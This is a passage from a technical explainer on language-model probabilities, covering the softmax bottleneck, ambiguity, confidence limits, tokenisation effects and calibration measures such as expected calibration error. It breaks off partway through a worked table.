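The effect was large in small models. Demeter and colleagues trained recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) on Wikipedia text and used an approximate test to separate words inside the hull from the rest. From each group, they took the 500 words that had reached the highest probabilities on the training text. With 50 hidden numbers, these maximum probabilities averaged 0.004% for words inside the hull and 44.3% for the rest. With 200 hidden numbers, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%, but in a mixture of softmaxes of the same size they were 40.0% and 97.3%. Adding simple counts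 of three-word sequences to a mixture model with 100 hidden numbers reduced the perplexity of words inside the hull from 645.6 to 306.7. The perplexity of all the test text barely changed, from 67.4 to 67.0, because these words are rare.

This problem is much rarer in larger models. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) presents an exact test that searches for a hidden state that ranks a given token first, and can prove that none exists. The test found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from one collection, whose hidden states have 512 numbers. Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters or corrupted text, and only two were recognisable word stems. With 10,000 randomly placed token vectors, the researchers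 expected no unreachable tokens once $d$ exceeded about 30.

The bottleneck still restricts the order of the tokens below the first. Grivas and colleagues show that with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings. Training determines which 12 but cannot increase the number.

### How many probabilities a model can get right

For confidence calibration, only the probability of the top token matters. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state with two dimensions is enough to set that probability, for any vocabulary size $V$. If the token vectors lie at different points on a circle, the token whose vector the hidden state points towards has the highest logit. Lengthening the hidden state from zero then raises that token's probability smoothly from $1/V$ to as close to 1 as we like. The model can therefore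 choose both the top token and its probability.

More hidden numbers allow control over more of the distribution. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied contexts in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They proved that one set of token vectors can represent every such distribution if

$$d \ge 2k.$$

The proof uses *cyclic polytopes*. In $d$ dimensions, any $k \le d/2$ corners of a cyclic polytope lie on a common face. If the token vectors are the corners, then for any $k$ tokens there is a hidden state that gives them equal logits and every other token a lower one. Lengthening this hidden state pushes the probability of the other tokens towards zero and that of each of the $k$ tokens towards $1/k$. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this works for any set of up to 2,048 tokens. A real network only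 approximates the right hidden state, and tolerating this error requires $d$ to be larger by a factor that grows with $\log(V/k)$.

The conclusion seems to extend to real distributions, which are not uniform. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) examines how many of the top probabilities a model can set correctly when the rest are left free. Its bounds show that even random token vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and tests on random and trained output layers support these bounds. The paper also derives an upper limit on how many probabilities any output layer can specify.

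These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem. If only the likely tokens matter, the logits of the unlikely ones can take any sufficiently low values, which makes a low-rank table much easier to find. The errors that the bottleneck forces can therefore fall in the tail of the distribution. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) treats this as a reason to cut off the tail when sampling.

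### Comparing models with their training text

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) directly tests whether the bottleneck explains the errors of trained models. The tests used Pythia, a family of open models with public training text and up to 12 billion parameters. For each of about 84,000 contexts in that text, Izzo counted how often each token came next. An unrestricted model would minimize its training loss by returning exactly these frequencies.

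Izzo then fitted a table of logits to the frequencies, limiting its rank to 2,560, the hidden size of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each hidden state could take any value, since no network had to compute it from the text. The fitted distributions were much closer to the observed frequencies than those of any trained Pythia model, even the largest. On these contexts, the bottleneck allows far more accurate predictions than the models make.

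The result is weaker evidence about natural language as a whole. The fit had about 215 million free parameters for the hidden states alone and covered 84,000 contexts, whereas Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo notes that it is an open question whether the low rank persists with more contexts. Many of the frequency distributions were also easy to represent. The median entropy was 0.24, which usually means that one token accounts for most of the cases, and a hidden state with only two numbers can represent a single dominant token.

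Trained models also have an approximate low-rank structure that the output layer does not impose. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built larger tables in which each row is an opening text and the columns hold the logits after many continuations. Such a table could have a rank far above $d$, because each continuation produces a new hidden state. But the tables were close to low rank in a wide range of open models. This pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged early. It suggests that much of what models learn about text has a simple structure, although it does not show that language itself does.

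### Effects on training

Even if the output layer can express much better distributions than models learn, the bottleneck might make those distributions hard to learn. Training adjusts the logits using the *gradient* of the log loss. For each token, the gradient is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. In the earlier weather example, if sun comes next, the gradient is −0.356 for sun, 0.237 for rain, 0.087 for snow and 0.032 for the end marker. A real model has $V$ such numbers, but the output layer passes only $d$ combinations of them back to the rest of the network.

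Godey and Artzi found that the output layer removed 95–99% of the gradient's length in five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They argue that this makes training inefficient, because what remains points in a very different direction from the full gradient. But the removed part describes changes to the logits that no small change in the hidden state could produce. The network still receives the correct gradient for its hidden state, so the percentage alone does not show how inefficient training is.

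Their experiments give a better idea of how much a narrow layer slows training. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer, but passed the final hidden state through a narrower layer of between 32 and 4,096 numbers. The widest model needed only 700 million tokens of text to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, about 16 times as many. Loss fell with every increase in width, even from 2,048 to 4,096. But a narrower layer reduces both the gradient and the set of reachable distributions, so the experiments don't show which caused the difference.

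To separate the effects of reachability and the lost gradient, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single random token. Their model learned the rule with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried and often wrote a different token after the first. Reachability cannot explain this failure, because two hidden numbers are enough to represent the language and the model had 576. The lost gradient might explain it, but some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each token. The amount of training text was fixed at 41 million tokens, so the larger vocabulary reduced the average number of appearances per token from about 40,000 to about 300.

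### Why ambiguous contexts are harder

The errors that remain after training are unevenly spread. Zucchet and colleagues argue that a distribution is harder to learn the more tokens it covers, which they call the *curse of ambiguity*. Their argument draws on the requirement $d \ge 2k$ and on how many distributions an output layer can store.

Suppose each of $n$ contexts has a random hidden state of length 1 and its own set of $k$ equally likely next tokens. A simple learning rule adds a pattern to the output layer for each context, raising the logits of its $k$ tokens by 1 relative to the others. Random hidden states are only roughly perpendicular, so when the model meets one context, the patterns for all the others interfere slightly. The variance of this interference in each logit is about $nk/(dV)$. The correct tokens stand out only while it is well below 1, so the number of contexts the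 layer can store is proportional to

$$\frac{dV}{k}.$$

A context with ten possible next tokens thus uses as much capacity as ten contexts with one each. Zucchet and colleagues also proved that no other choice of token vectors can do much better in this setting, because the upper limit has the same form apart from logarithmic factors.

Ambiguity also slows learning. If ten tokens are equally likely to follow a context, each appears in only about a tenth of the training examples with that context, and each example raises the probability of one token while lowering the probabilities of the other nine. If only one token can follow, every example raises the probability of that token.

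A test of the theory used a transformer with 4 million parameters and artificial text generated from known next-word distributions, each depending only on the previous two words. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model was less accurate where more words could follow. It consistently gave too much probability to words that never followed, so its distributions were too spread out. A larger hidden state improved accuracy in ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference where only one word was possible, as the theory predicts. Training on the true distributions instead of single sampled words had the same effect.

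The true distribution of ordinary text is unknown, so they compared two base models from the OLMo 2 family and treated the 13-billion-parameter model's distribution as the true one. They measured ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, which equals $k$ for a uniform distribution over $k$ tokens, and estimated how common each context was by counting other contexts with similar hidden states. Among equally common contexts, the 1-billion-parameter model differed more from the larger model when the context was more ambiguous. The comparison cannot detect errors that the two models share, and the larger model presumably has the same problem with ambiguous contexts to some degree.

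Izzo's counts avoid that problem and show the same pattern. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the observed frequencies and the error of the largest Pythia model was 0.81. One such context, the start of a line of Java code where the next token begins a variable name, occurred 14,151 times. The observed next tokens were about as varied as a uniform choice among 310 tokens, while the model's distribution was as spread out as a uniform choice among 1,000. Errors were smaller for longer contexts.

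The results suggest that these probabilities are more trustworthy when one token dominates than when hundreds are plausible, and that the typical error in ambiguous contexts is too little certainty. Both findings come from base models, and post-training can change the distributions a great deal.

### A ceiling on confidence

The number of tokens also affects how confident a model can be. Suppose the top logit is higher than all the others by $g$, and the others are equal. The softmax then gives the top token a probability of

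$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)e^{-g}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(V-1).$$

The second term increases with vocabulary size. Each of the other tokens may be very improbable, but their probabilities add up. The table gives the logit gap needed for several levels of confidence.

| Top probability | $V$ = 32,000 | $V$ = 128,000 | $V$ = 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
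| 0.9 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| 0.999 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 19.4 |

If something limits the size of the logits, it also limits confidence. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, derive such a limit from the size of the hidden state. Let $\sigma_h$ be the largest absolute value that any entry of the hidden state can take, and $\sigma_C$ the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. The hidden state then has length at most $\sigma_h\sqrt{d}$, and the list of logits has length at most

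$$R = \sigma_C\,\sigma_h\sqrt{d}.$$

For a logit vector of length $R$, the distribution is most concentrated when one logit is high and the rest are equal. The gap between the high logit and the others is then $R\sqrt{V/(V-1)}$, which is nearly $R$ for a large vocabulary. Substituting this gap into the formula for $p$ gives the highest confidence the model can reach. Huang and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on entropy. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a maximum confidence of 0.99, the bound is about 0.17 nats.

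For a given confidence, the top logit's required lead over the average of the others is smallest when the others are all equal. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits of several models from highest to lowest and found that they fall roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the rank, with a slope of 1.4 to 1.7. If this pattern held with a slope of 1.5 for every token below the first in a vocabulary of 128,000, a confidence of 0.99 would require the top logit to be only about 6.1 above the second, but about 21 above the average of the others, compared with 16.4 if the others were equal.

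Huang and colleagues use the floor to explain why label smoothing, a training method that discourages high confidence, improved calibration less in small models with large vocabularies. They suggest that such models cannot become very confident. For a fixed $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_h$, a smaller $d$ does lower the ceiling. But training can change both $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_h$, so a model with a small hidden state can compensate with longer token vectors.

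Measured entropies suggest that the floor is too low to matter, at least in Pythia. In the tenth of Izzo's contexts where the 2.8-billion-parameter model best matched the observed frequencies, its predictions had a median entropy of 0.0008, which requires a top probability above 0.9999. Even the 410-million-parameter model had a median of 0.005 in its best tenth, which requires a top probability above 0.999. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and increasing it to 128,000 would raise the necessary gap by less than 1.

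Gemma 2 2B was evidently too confident after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on one set of instructions, although its small hidden state and very large vocabulary should make it especially exposed to the floor. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, and label smoothing, which discourages high confidence, cut the gap to 12.5 points. The size of the vocabulary may not matter at all for questions like these. If we rescale the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to 1, a letter reaches a confidence of 0.99 when its logit is only 5.7 higher than each of the other three.

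Soft-capping, the transformation $s\tanh(z/s)$ described earlier, cannot explain why a model is overconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute Gemma's behaviour to it, writing that it lowers the entropy floor and so allows small models to become overconfident, but their theorem implies that it raises the floor. Soft-capping moves every logit closer to zero, which reduces $R$, just as a temperature above 1 does. With a cap of 30, logits can still differ by almost 60, far more than any gap in the table, so soft-capping at that level would hardly restrict confidence.

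### Calibration with a single hidden number

None of these limits makes calibration impossible. The constant forecaster described earlier returns the overall token frequencies in every context. It needs only one hidden number, always equal to 1, and a vector for each token equal to the logarithm of that token's frequency. All rows of its logit table are identical, so the table has rank one, the tightest possible bottleneck. The model is still canonically calibrated, as long as every token occurs somewhere in the text.

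A larger hidden state lets a model distinguish more kinds of context while staying calibrated. With $d$ hidden numbers, a model can sort contexts into $d$ groups and return the average distribution of each group. The logit table then has at most $d$ different rows, so its rank is at most $d$, and the model is still canonically calibrated if every token occurs in every group. A model with 4,096 hidden numbers could distinguish 4,096 kinds of context this way. The theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out producing the exact distribution for every individual context, which is more demanding than calibration.

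Training does not necessarily lead to the calibrated option, however. Suppose there are two equally common contexts. After the first, sun, rain and snow have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After the second, the probabilities of sun and rain are swapped. With one hidden number, a model can return the average distribution, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), in both contexts. This is calibrated, with an average log loss of 0.95. But the model reaches its lowest possible loss, 0.69, by returning about (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) in the first context and swapping the values for sun and rain in the second. These predictions distinguish the contexts but are miscalibrated. The model gives its top token a probability of 0.75 when that token is right 80% of the time, and it gives snow a probability of 0.20, twice its actual frequency. A second hidden number would let the model match both contexts exactly.

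## Choosing the event whose probability is to be checked

Most of the examples so far concern the next token. Someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know whether its answer is right, which is a different event and can have a very different probability. "The model's confidence" has no definite value until we specify the possible outcomes. Four choices of outcomes are common.

| Event | How its probability follows from next-token distributions | When it suits |
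|---|---|---|
| A particular token comes next | Read it from the softmax | Predicting or compressing text |
| The answer is option B | Add the probabilities of the tokens that stand for B, and divide by the total for all options | Multiple-choice questions |
| The model writes exactly this text | Multiply the token probabilities, including the end marker's | Answers with one acceptable form, such as a chess move in standard notation |
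| The answer has this meaning | Add the probabilities of all texts with that meaning | Open questions |

Pretraining directly concerns only the events in the first row. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the target of pretraining as the relative frequency of each passage among all passages of the same length. A high probability therefore means that a text is typical, so a popular misconception can have a high probability.

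### Options in a multiple-choice question

Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the letters A to D have probabilities 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The other 0.90 belongs to tokens such as a line break or the first word of an explanation. Rescaling the four letters to add up to one, as described earlier, gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The model writes A next with probability 0.06, and it writes A with probability 0.60 *given* that it writes one of the four letters. If A is right in 60% of such questions, 0.60 is a calibrated confidence in the answer. Using 0.06 as the confidence would make the model look severely underconfident, even if 0.06 were an accurate probability for the next token.

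However, the rescaled number depends on only a tenth of the probability. If the model starts with an explanation instead of a letter, it may end up preferring another letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both definitions of confidence and notes that neither measures the probability of the final answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) first report the total probability on the valid options, and compare the options only when that total is above about 0.75. When the options were two colours of marble, the total was between 0.30 and 0.54 for base models and between 0.54 and 1.00 for instruction-tuned ones.

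One option can also correspond to several tokens, because many vocabularies contain both "A" and " A" with a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants, which can change which option ranks highest. An option with two variants at 0.25 each ranks above an option with a single variant at 0.40, although a model that always writes its most probable token would write the 0.40 option. The same study asked models for a total score from 0 to 24, where the token "1" might be the whole answer or the start of "12". Its intended rule therefore calculates the probability of a score of 1 by multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that the next token is not a digit.

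*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that the way the space before an answer letter is tokenized can change a model's measured accuracy and calibration. The researchers tested 15 open models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt ended with a separate space token, and they compared the probabilities of the letters without a space. In the other, the prompt ended at the colon, and they compared the probabilities of the letters with a leading space. Accuracy was higher in the second version for every model, and calibration was usually better. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7, though for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The change also moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, ahead of the Llama model.

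### Several token encodings of one text

This may be because the *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens, normally attaches a space to the letter that follows. A separate space token followed by a letter would then be rare in training.

Most tokenisers use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. The tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, and this split is called the text's *canonical* encoding. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", but "Th" and "ing" are also in its vocabulary, so a model can write the same word by generating those two tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of encodings of "Hello, world". The probability of a text is the sum over all its encodings, but people usually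 count only the canonical one.

The other encodings never occur in the training data, but the softmax gives them some probability anyway. Let $Z$ be the probability that a text generated by the model has a canonical encoding. Setting all other encodings to zero and dividing the rest by $Z$ lowers the log loss of every canonically encoded text by exactly

$$-\log_2 Z \text{ bits}.$$

Vieira and colleagues estimated this reduction for three GPT-2 models and three Llama models. It ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 bits, so $Z$ was between about 0.57 and 0.25. The models therefore assigned between 43% and 75% of the probability over whole texts to encodings that the tokeniser never produces. Llama 3.1 8B assigned about 62%.

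These shares are large because the texts are long, and one unusual split makes a whole encoding non-canonical. If each token had a 0.1% chance of departing from the canonical encoding, 63% of 1,000-token texts would be affected, but only 0.5% of five-token answers. Short answers are therefore rarely affected, though odd formatting can be an exception. For the opening of a Wikipedia article with unusual spacing, the canonical encoding had only 2.7% of the text's probability under GPT-2 and ranked fourth among the encodings examined.

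### Competing wordings

Adding up the probabilities of a text's encodings gives the probability of that exact text, but an answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. The first token is "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's" with probability 0.3 and "The" with probability 0.3, and every continuation gives Paris as the answer. The model's confidence is 0.4 if the event is that the next token is "Paris", and 1 if the event is that the answer is Paris. The 0.4 may accurately reflect how often people begin such a reply with "Paris".

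Token confidence can also be higher than the model's confidence in its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.95 as the first token, then give Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 when it comes to name the city. The first token's probability is almost no guide to the model's confidence in Canberra. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, next-token confidence is meaningful when one token contains the whole response, as in true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

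*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how competing wordings of the same answer affect models that choose from a list by comparing the probabilities of the listed texts. Suppose the list contains "computer" and "sofa", and the model gives "sofa" 0.35, "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and unrelated texts 0.10. The model chooses "sofa", although "computer" and "PC", which mean the same thing here, have a total probability of 0.55.

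*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost in this way as

$$\sum_{\ell}\bigl[P(G_\ell) - P(\ell)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ runs over the listed options and $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings of option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. In the example, the loss is 0.25. The loss is hard to measure in practice because nobody can list every synonym, but the paper gives a simple test. If the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition between wordings cannot change the model's choice. Here the unlisted texts have 0.35 and the gap is only 0.05, so it can.

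Even when an answer passes this test, its confidence can still be wrong. Suppose "sofa" had probability 0.70 and "computer" 0.20. The remaining 0.10 could not change which option is more probable. Rescaling over the two options would give "sofa" a confidence of 0.78, but if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to "PC", another name for the computer, the correct figure would be 0.70.

Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability by the probability the model gives the same wording when the prompt indicates the kind of task but leaves out the question. This helps options with rare wordings. The ratio can rank the options, but it is not a probability because it can exceed 1.

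### Dividing by length

Taking the $n$-th root of the probability of an $n$-token text is the same as dividing its log-probability by $n$. The table applies this to three replies about France. The last probability in each list is for the end marker, which counts as a token here.

| Complete reply | Token probabilities | Probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
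| It's Paris | 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.3, then 0.95 six times | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The model can write only one of these replies, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. They add up to 0.80, and other wordings account for the remaining 0.20. The scores, however, add up to 2.01. The longest reply has the highest score, although "Paris" is the most probable reply.

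The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of any event. It also depends on the tokeniser. If "Paris" were two tokens instead of one and the reply's probability stayed at 0.36, its score would rise from 0.60 to 0.71. Dividing the three scores by 2.01 would make them add up to one, but including a fourth wording would change all the normalised scores. Like miscalibrated probabilities, these scores may still rank answers well, but a score of 0.8 is not by itself a reason to expect 80% accuracy.

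### Adding up all texts with the same meaning

To get the probability of an answer rather than a wording, Nakkiran and colleagues use a *collapsing function* $B$, which assigns each possible response $z$ to a question $x$ to one of $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ is the sum over all the responses in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

This turns a distribution over an enormous number of texts into a point in the small simplex $\Delta^{K-1}$. With the classes Paris, Rome and "anything else", the simplex is a triangle like the one for the weather, and the example model's distribution is at the Paris corner.

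Other choices of $B$ give other events. If $B$ groups texts by their first token, each class corresponds to a possible next token. If $B$ puts every text in its own class, each class corresponds to an exact text. A model can be calibrated for one choice of $B$ and miscalibrated for another.

Psycholinguists face the same choice when they use a word's log loss to predict how hard it is to read. They can treat "don't" as one unit or split it into "do" and "n't". *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should make this choice explicitly instead of inheriting it from a tokeniser, because it determines which events receive probabilities. The paper also requires the mapping from text to units to give every text exactly one result. For answers, this means a refusal needs a class and "Paris or Lyon" cannot count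 towards both cities. Otherwise the class probabilities might not add up to one.

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the probability of each answer by sampling, since nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses. They generate many responses at temperature 1, use another language model to extract a short answer from each, and calculate each answer's share of the total. This estimate has some sampling error. The extracting model also helps define the event. If it treats "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state as the same answer, the measured confidence can go up even though the model under test hasn't changed.

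The next table shows why calibration for texts and calibration for answers can differ. A model gives the same three probabilities for every question in a collection, and the last two columns show two possible records of how often the reference answer took each form.

| Response | Model's probability | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, short wording | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| First answer, long wording | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
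| A different answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In record 1, the model's most likely text occurs 40% of the time, as predicted. But the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right only half the time. In record 2, the first answer is right 70% of the time, as predicted, but the most likely text occurs half as often as predicted. Canonical calibration over exact texts is stricter and would carry over to any fixed grouping, because if every text occurs as often as predicted, so does every group of texts. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often calibrated for meanings, although nobody trained them for it.

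### Three readings of one probability

Even after we name the event, the ideal probability depends on what the model is supposed to do. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to distinguish three aims. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coins mention heads more often, so 75% of the relevant texts continue with "heads".

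A model of *how text is distributed* should give "heads" a probability of 0.75. A model of *how events are distributed* should give it 0.6. A model that has to guess an unseen flip, and gets credit only for being right, should always choose *the best response*. If it writes "heads" with probability $q$, its chance of being right is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads with probability 0.6 is right only 52% of the time.

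One distribution cannot give "heads" probabilities of 0.75, 0.6 and 1 at once. The text and event readings agree only if what people write reflects what happens. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. The event and best-response readings agree only if one outcome is certain or, as with a fair coin, all outcomes are equally likely, so every guess is equally good.

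The conflict arises only within a single context, because a model can behave differently in different contexts. If a witness in a story has seen the coin land and reports it honestly, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. If a quiz asks for a prediction, a contestant who knows the coin favors heads will always say heads, so the model should give "heads" a probability near 1.

Wagner and Abend criticise much research on calibration for assuming that a model should generate an answer as often as that answer is correct. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and no other answer is more likely to be right, a model that aims for accuracy should give it every time. This is a good argument about which answer to give, but people who use the probabilities as confidence still need to know whether they match how often the answers are correct, which can be tested.

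Predicting the next piece of text is sometimes the same as predicting which answer is right. Suppose a model has learned from exam papers that print the correct letter after each question. A base model can then be calibrated about correctness on such questions by predicting that letter well.

### Prompts that state the odds

When a prompt specifies the odds, the correct probabilities are known, so we can test directly whether a model's next-word probabilities match those of the events described. In one example from Lovering and colleagues, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the next word is the colour of the marble he takes out. The probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

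The researchers had told the instruction-tuned models to match the numbers in the text, so the models had no reason to guess the more likely colour every time. On the marble problems and a set of similar word problems, a rule that always gives 0.7 to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the 12 models. The errors also depended on irrelevant details. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles.

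Describing the coin or die as fair does little to even out the model's probabilities. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to flip a fair coin, and the model gave "heads" a probability of about 0.999. For a fair die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.92. They ran each prompt only five times, but they read the probabilities from the model's output rather than estimating them from the answers. In conversation, the same model described the correct odds.

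Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this contrast in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was evidently using them to pick the more likely option. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

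Raising the temperature is not a practical solution. On some tasks, the top two logits differed by 14, but odds of 70 to 30 require a difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Shrinking the difference that much would require a temperature of about 17, and the service's maximum was 2.

The best response to a request for a random draw is a random draw, so the event and best-response readings require the same probabilities. The model fails on both readings because it always chooses the likelier option, even though doing so can look like giving the best response.

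Post-training seems to be partly responsible. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. They used the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
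|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were far from perfect, and the instruction-tuned Llama did better than its base model on the 70/30 task, with a distance of 0.02 compared with the base model's 0.15. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier.

Someone who wants a model's estimate of the odds may therefore do better to ask the model to state a number. Wagner and Abend argue that, among the common ways of using a model, only this one is meant to estimate the probabilities of events. If a model writes "70%" with probability 0.99, the forecast to check is the 70%, which should match how often the event occurs. The 0.99 is only the probability that the model writes "70%". The softmax makes token probabilities sum to 1 but doesn't constrain stated numbers, so the percentages for several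 outcomes may not add up to 100.

A model's probabilities can also be wrong when the prompt does not supply the answer. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions from US opinion surveys with those of real respondents. When the model answered as 100 different people in turn, the average distance between its distribution of answers and the respondents' was 0.46. When it estimated the distribution directly, the distance fell to 0.22, compared with 0.03 on the tasks that stated the odds.

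## Measuring calibration over a large vocabulary

Once we have chosen an event, we can compare its predicted probabilities with how often it happens. When there are many possible outcomes, we must also decide whether to check only the largest probability in each distribution, each outcome's probability separately, or all the probabilities together.

### Three notions of calibration

Confidence calibration checks the least, because it concerns only the top answer. *Classwise calibration* checks every outcome separately. For each outcome $k$ and each probability $q$ that the model gives it,

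$$\Pr(y = k \mid p_k = q) = q,$$

where $y$ is the outcome that occurred. Canonical calibration, the strictest of the three, groups cases by the whole distribution instead of by one entry. For every distribution $\pi$ that the model returns,

$$\Pr(y = k \mid p = \pi) = \pi_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Suppose a forecaster always predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for sun, rain and snow, but 60% of days are sunny, 10% are rainy and 30% are snowy. The forecaster is confidence calibrated, because the top outcome occurs as often as predicted. But snow falls three times as often as predicted, so both of the other conditions fail.

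A forecaster can also satisfy the first two conditions and fail the third. In the next table, the three forecasts are equally common.

| Forecast (sun, rain, snow) | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0, 0.6) |

In every row, the confidence is 0.4 and the top outcome occurs 40% of the time. Sun has probability 0.3 in the first two rows, where it occurs on 60% and 0% of days, or 30% on average. The same holds for rain and snow, so the forecaster is also classwise calibrated. Yet the forecast in every row is badly wrong. For example, the first forecast gives snow a probability of 0.3, but snow never occurs when that forecast is made, so someone who paid 25 pence for a £1 bet on snow each time would always lose.

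A canonically calibrated model is also classwise and confidence calibrated, because its probabilities match the observed frequencies in every group of identical forecasts and therefore in any collection of such groups. A classwise calibrated model can still fail to be confidence calibrated. The classwise test groups all forecasts that assign an outcome the same probability, whether or not that outcome ranks first, so errors in the forecasts where it ranks first can cancel errors in those where it ranks lower.

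### Why nobody can test canonical calibration directly

A direct test would group the contexts for which the model returned the same distribution and count which tokens came next in each group. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two different contexts almost never produce exactly the same distribution. Apart from contexts that recur, such as the openings that Izzo counted, each group would contain one context and one next token. A single token is not enough to show that the distribution is wrong, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

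Rounding the probabilities creates larger groups, but only when there are few outcomes. The number of distributions whose entries are all multiples of 0.1 is $\binom{V+9}{10}$. That is 66 for three outcomes and 286 for four, so a direct test is realistic for multiple-choice questions. For 100,000 tokens it is about $3 \times 10^{43}$. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes an alternative to rounding that averages over nearby distributions, weighted by a Dirichlet kernel. This method also needs test cases that lie near one another, which are scarce in a simplex with so many dimensions.

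Failing either weaker test is still enough to show that a model is *not* canonically calibrated, but passing one does not show that it is.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). We sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and find the average confidence $C_m$ and the accuracy $A_m$ in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $n_m$ in each bin out of a total of $n$:

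$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert A_m - C_m\rvert.$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
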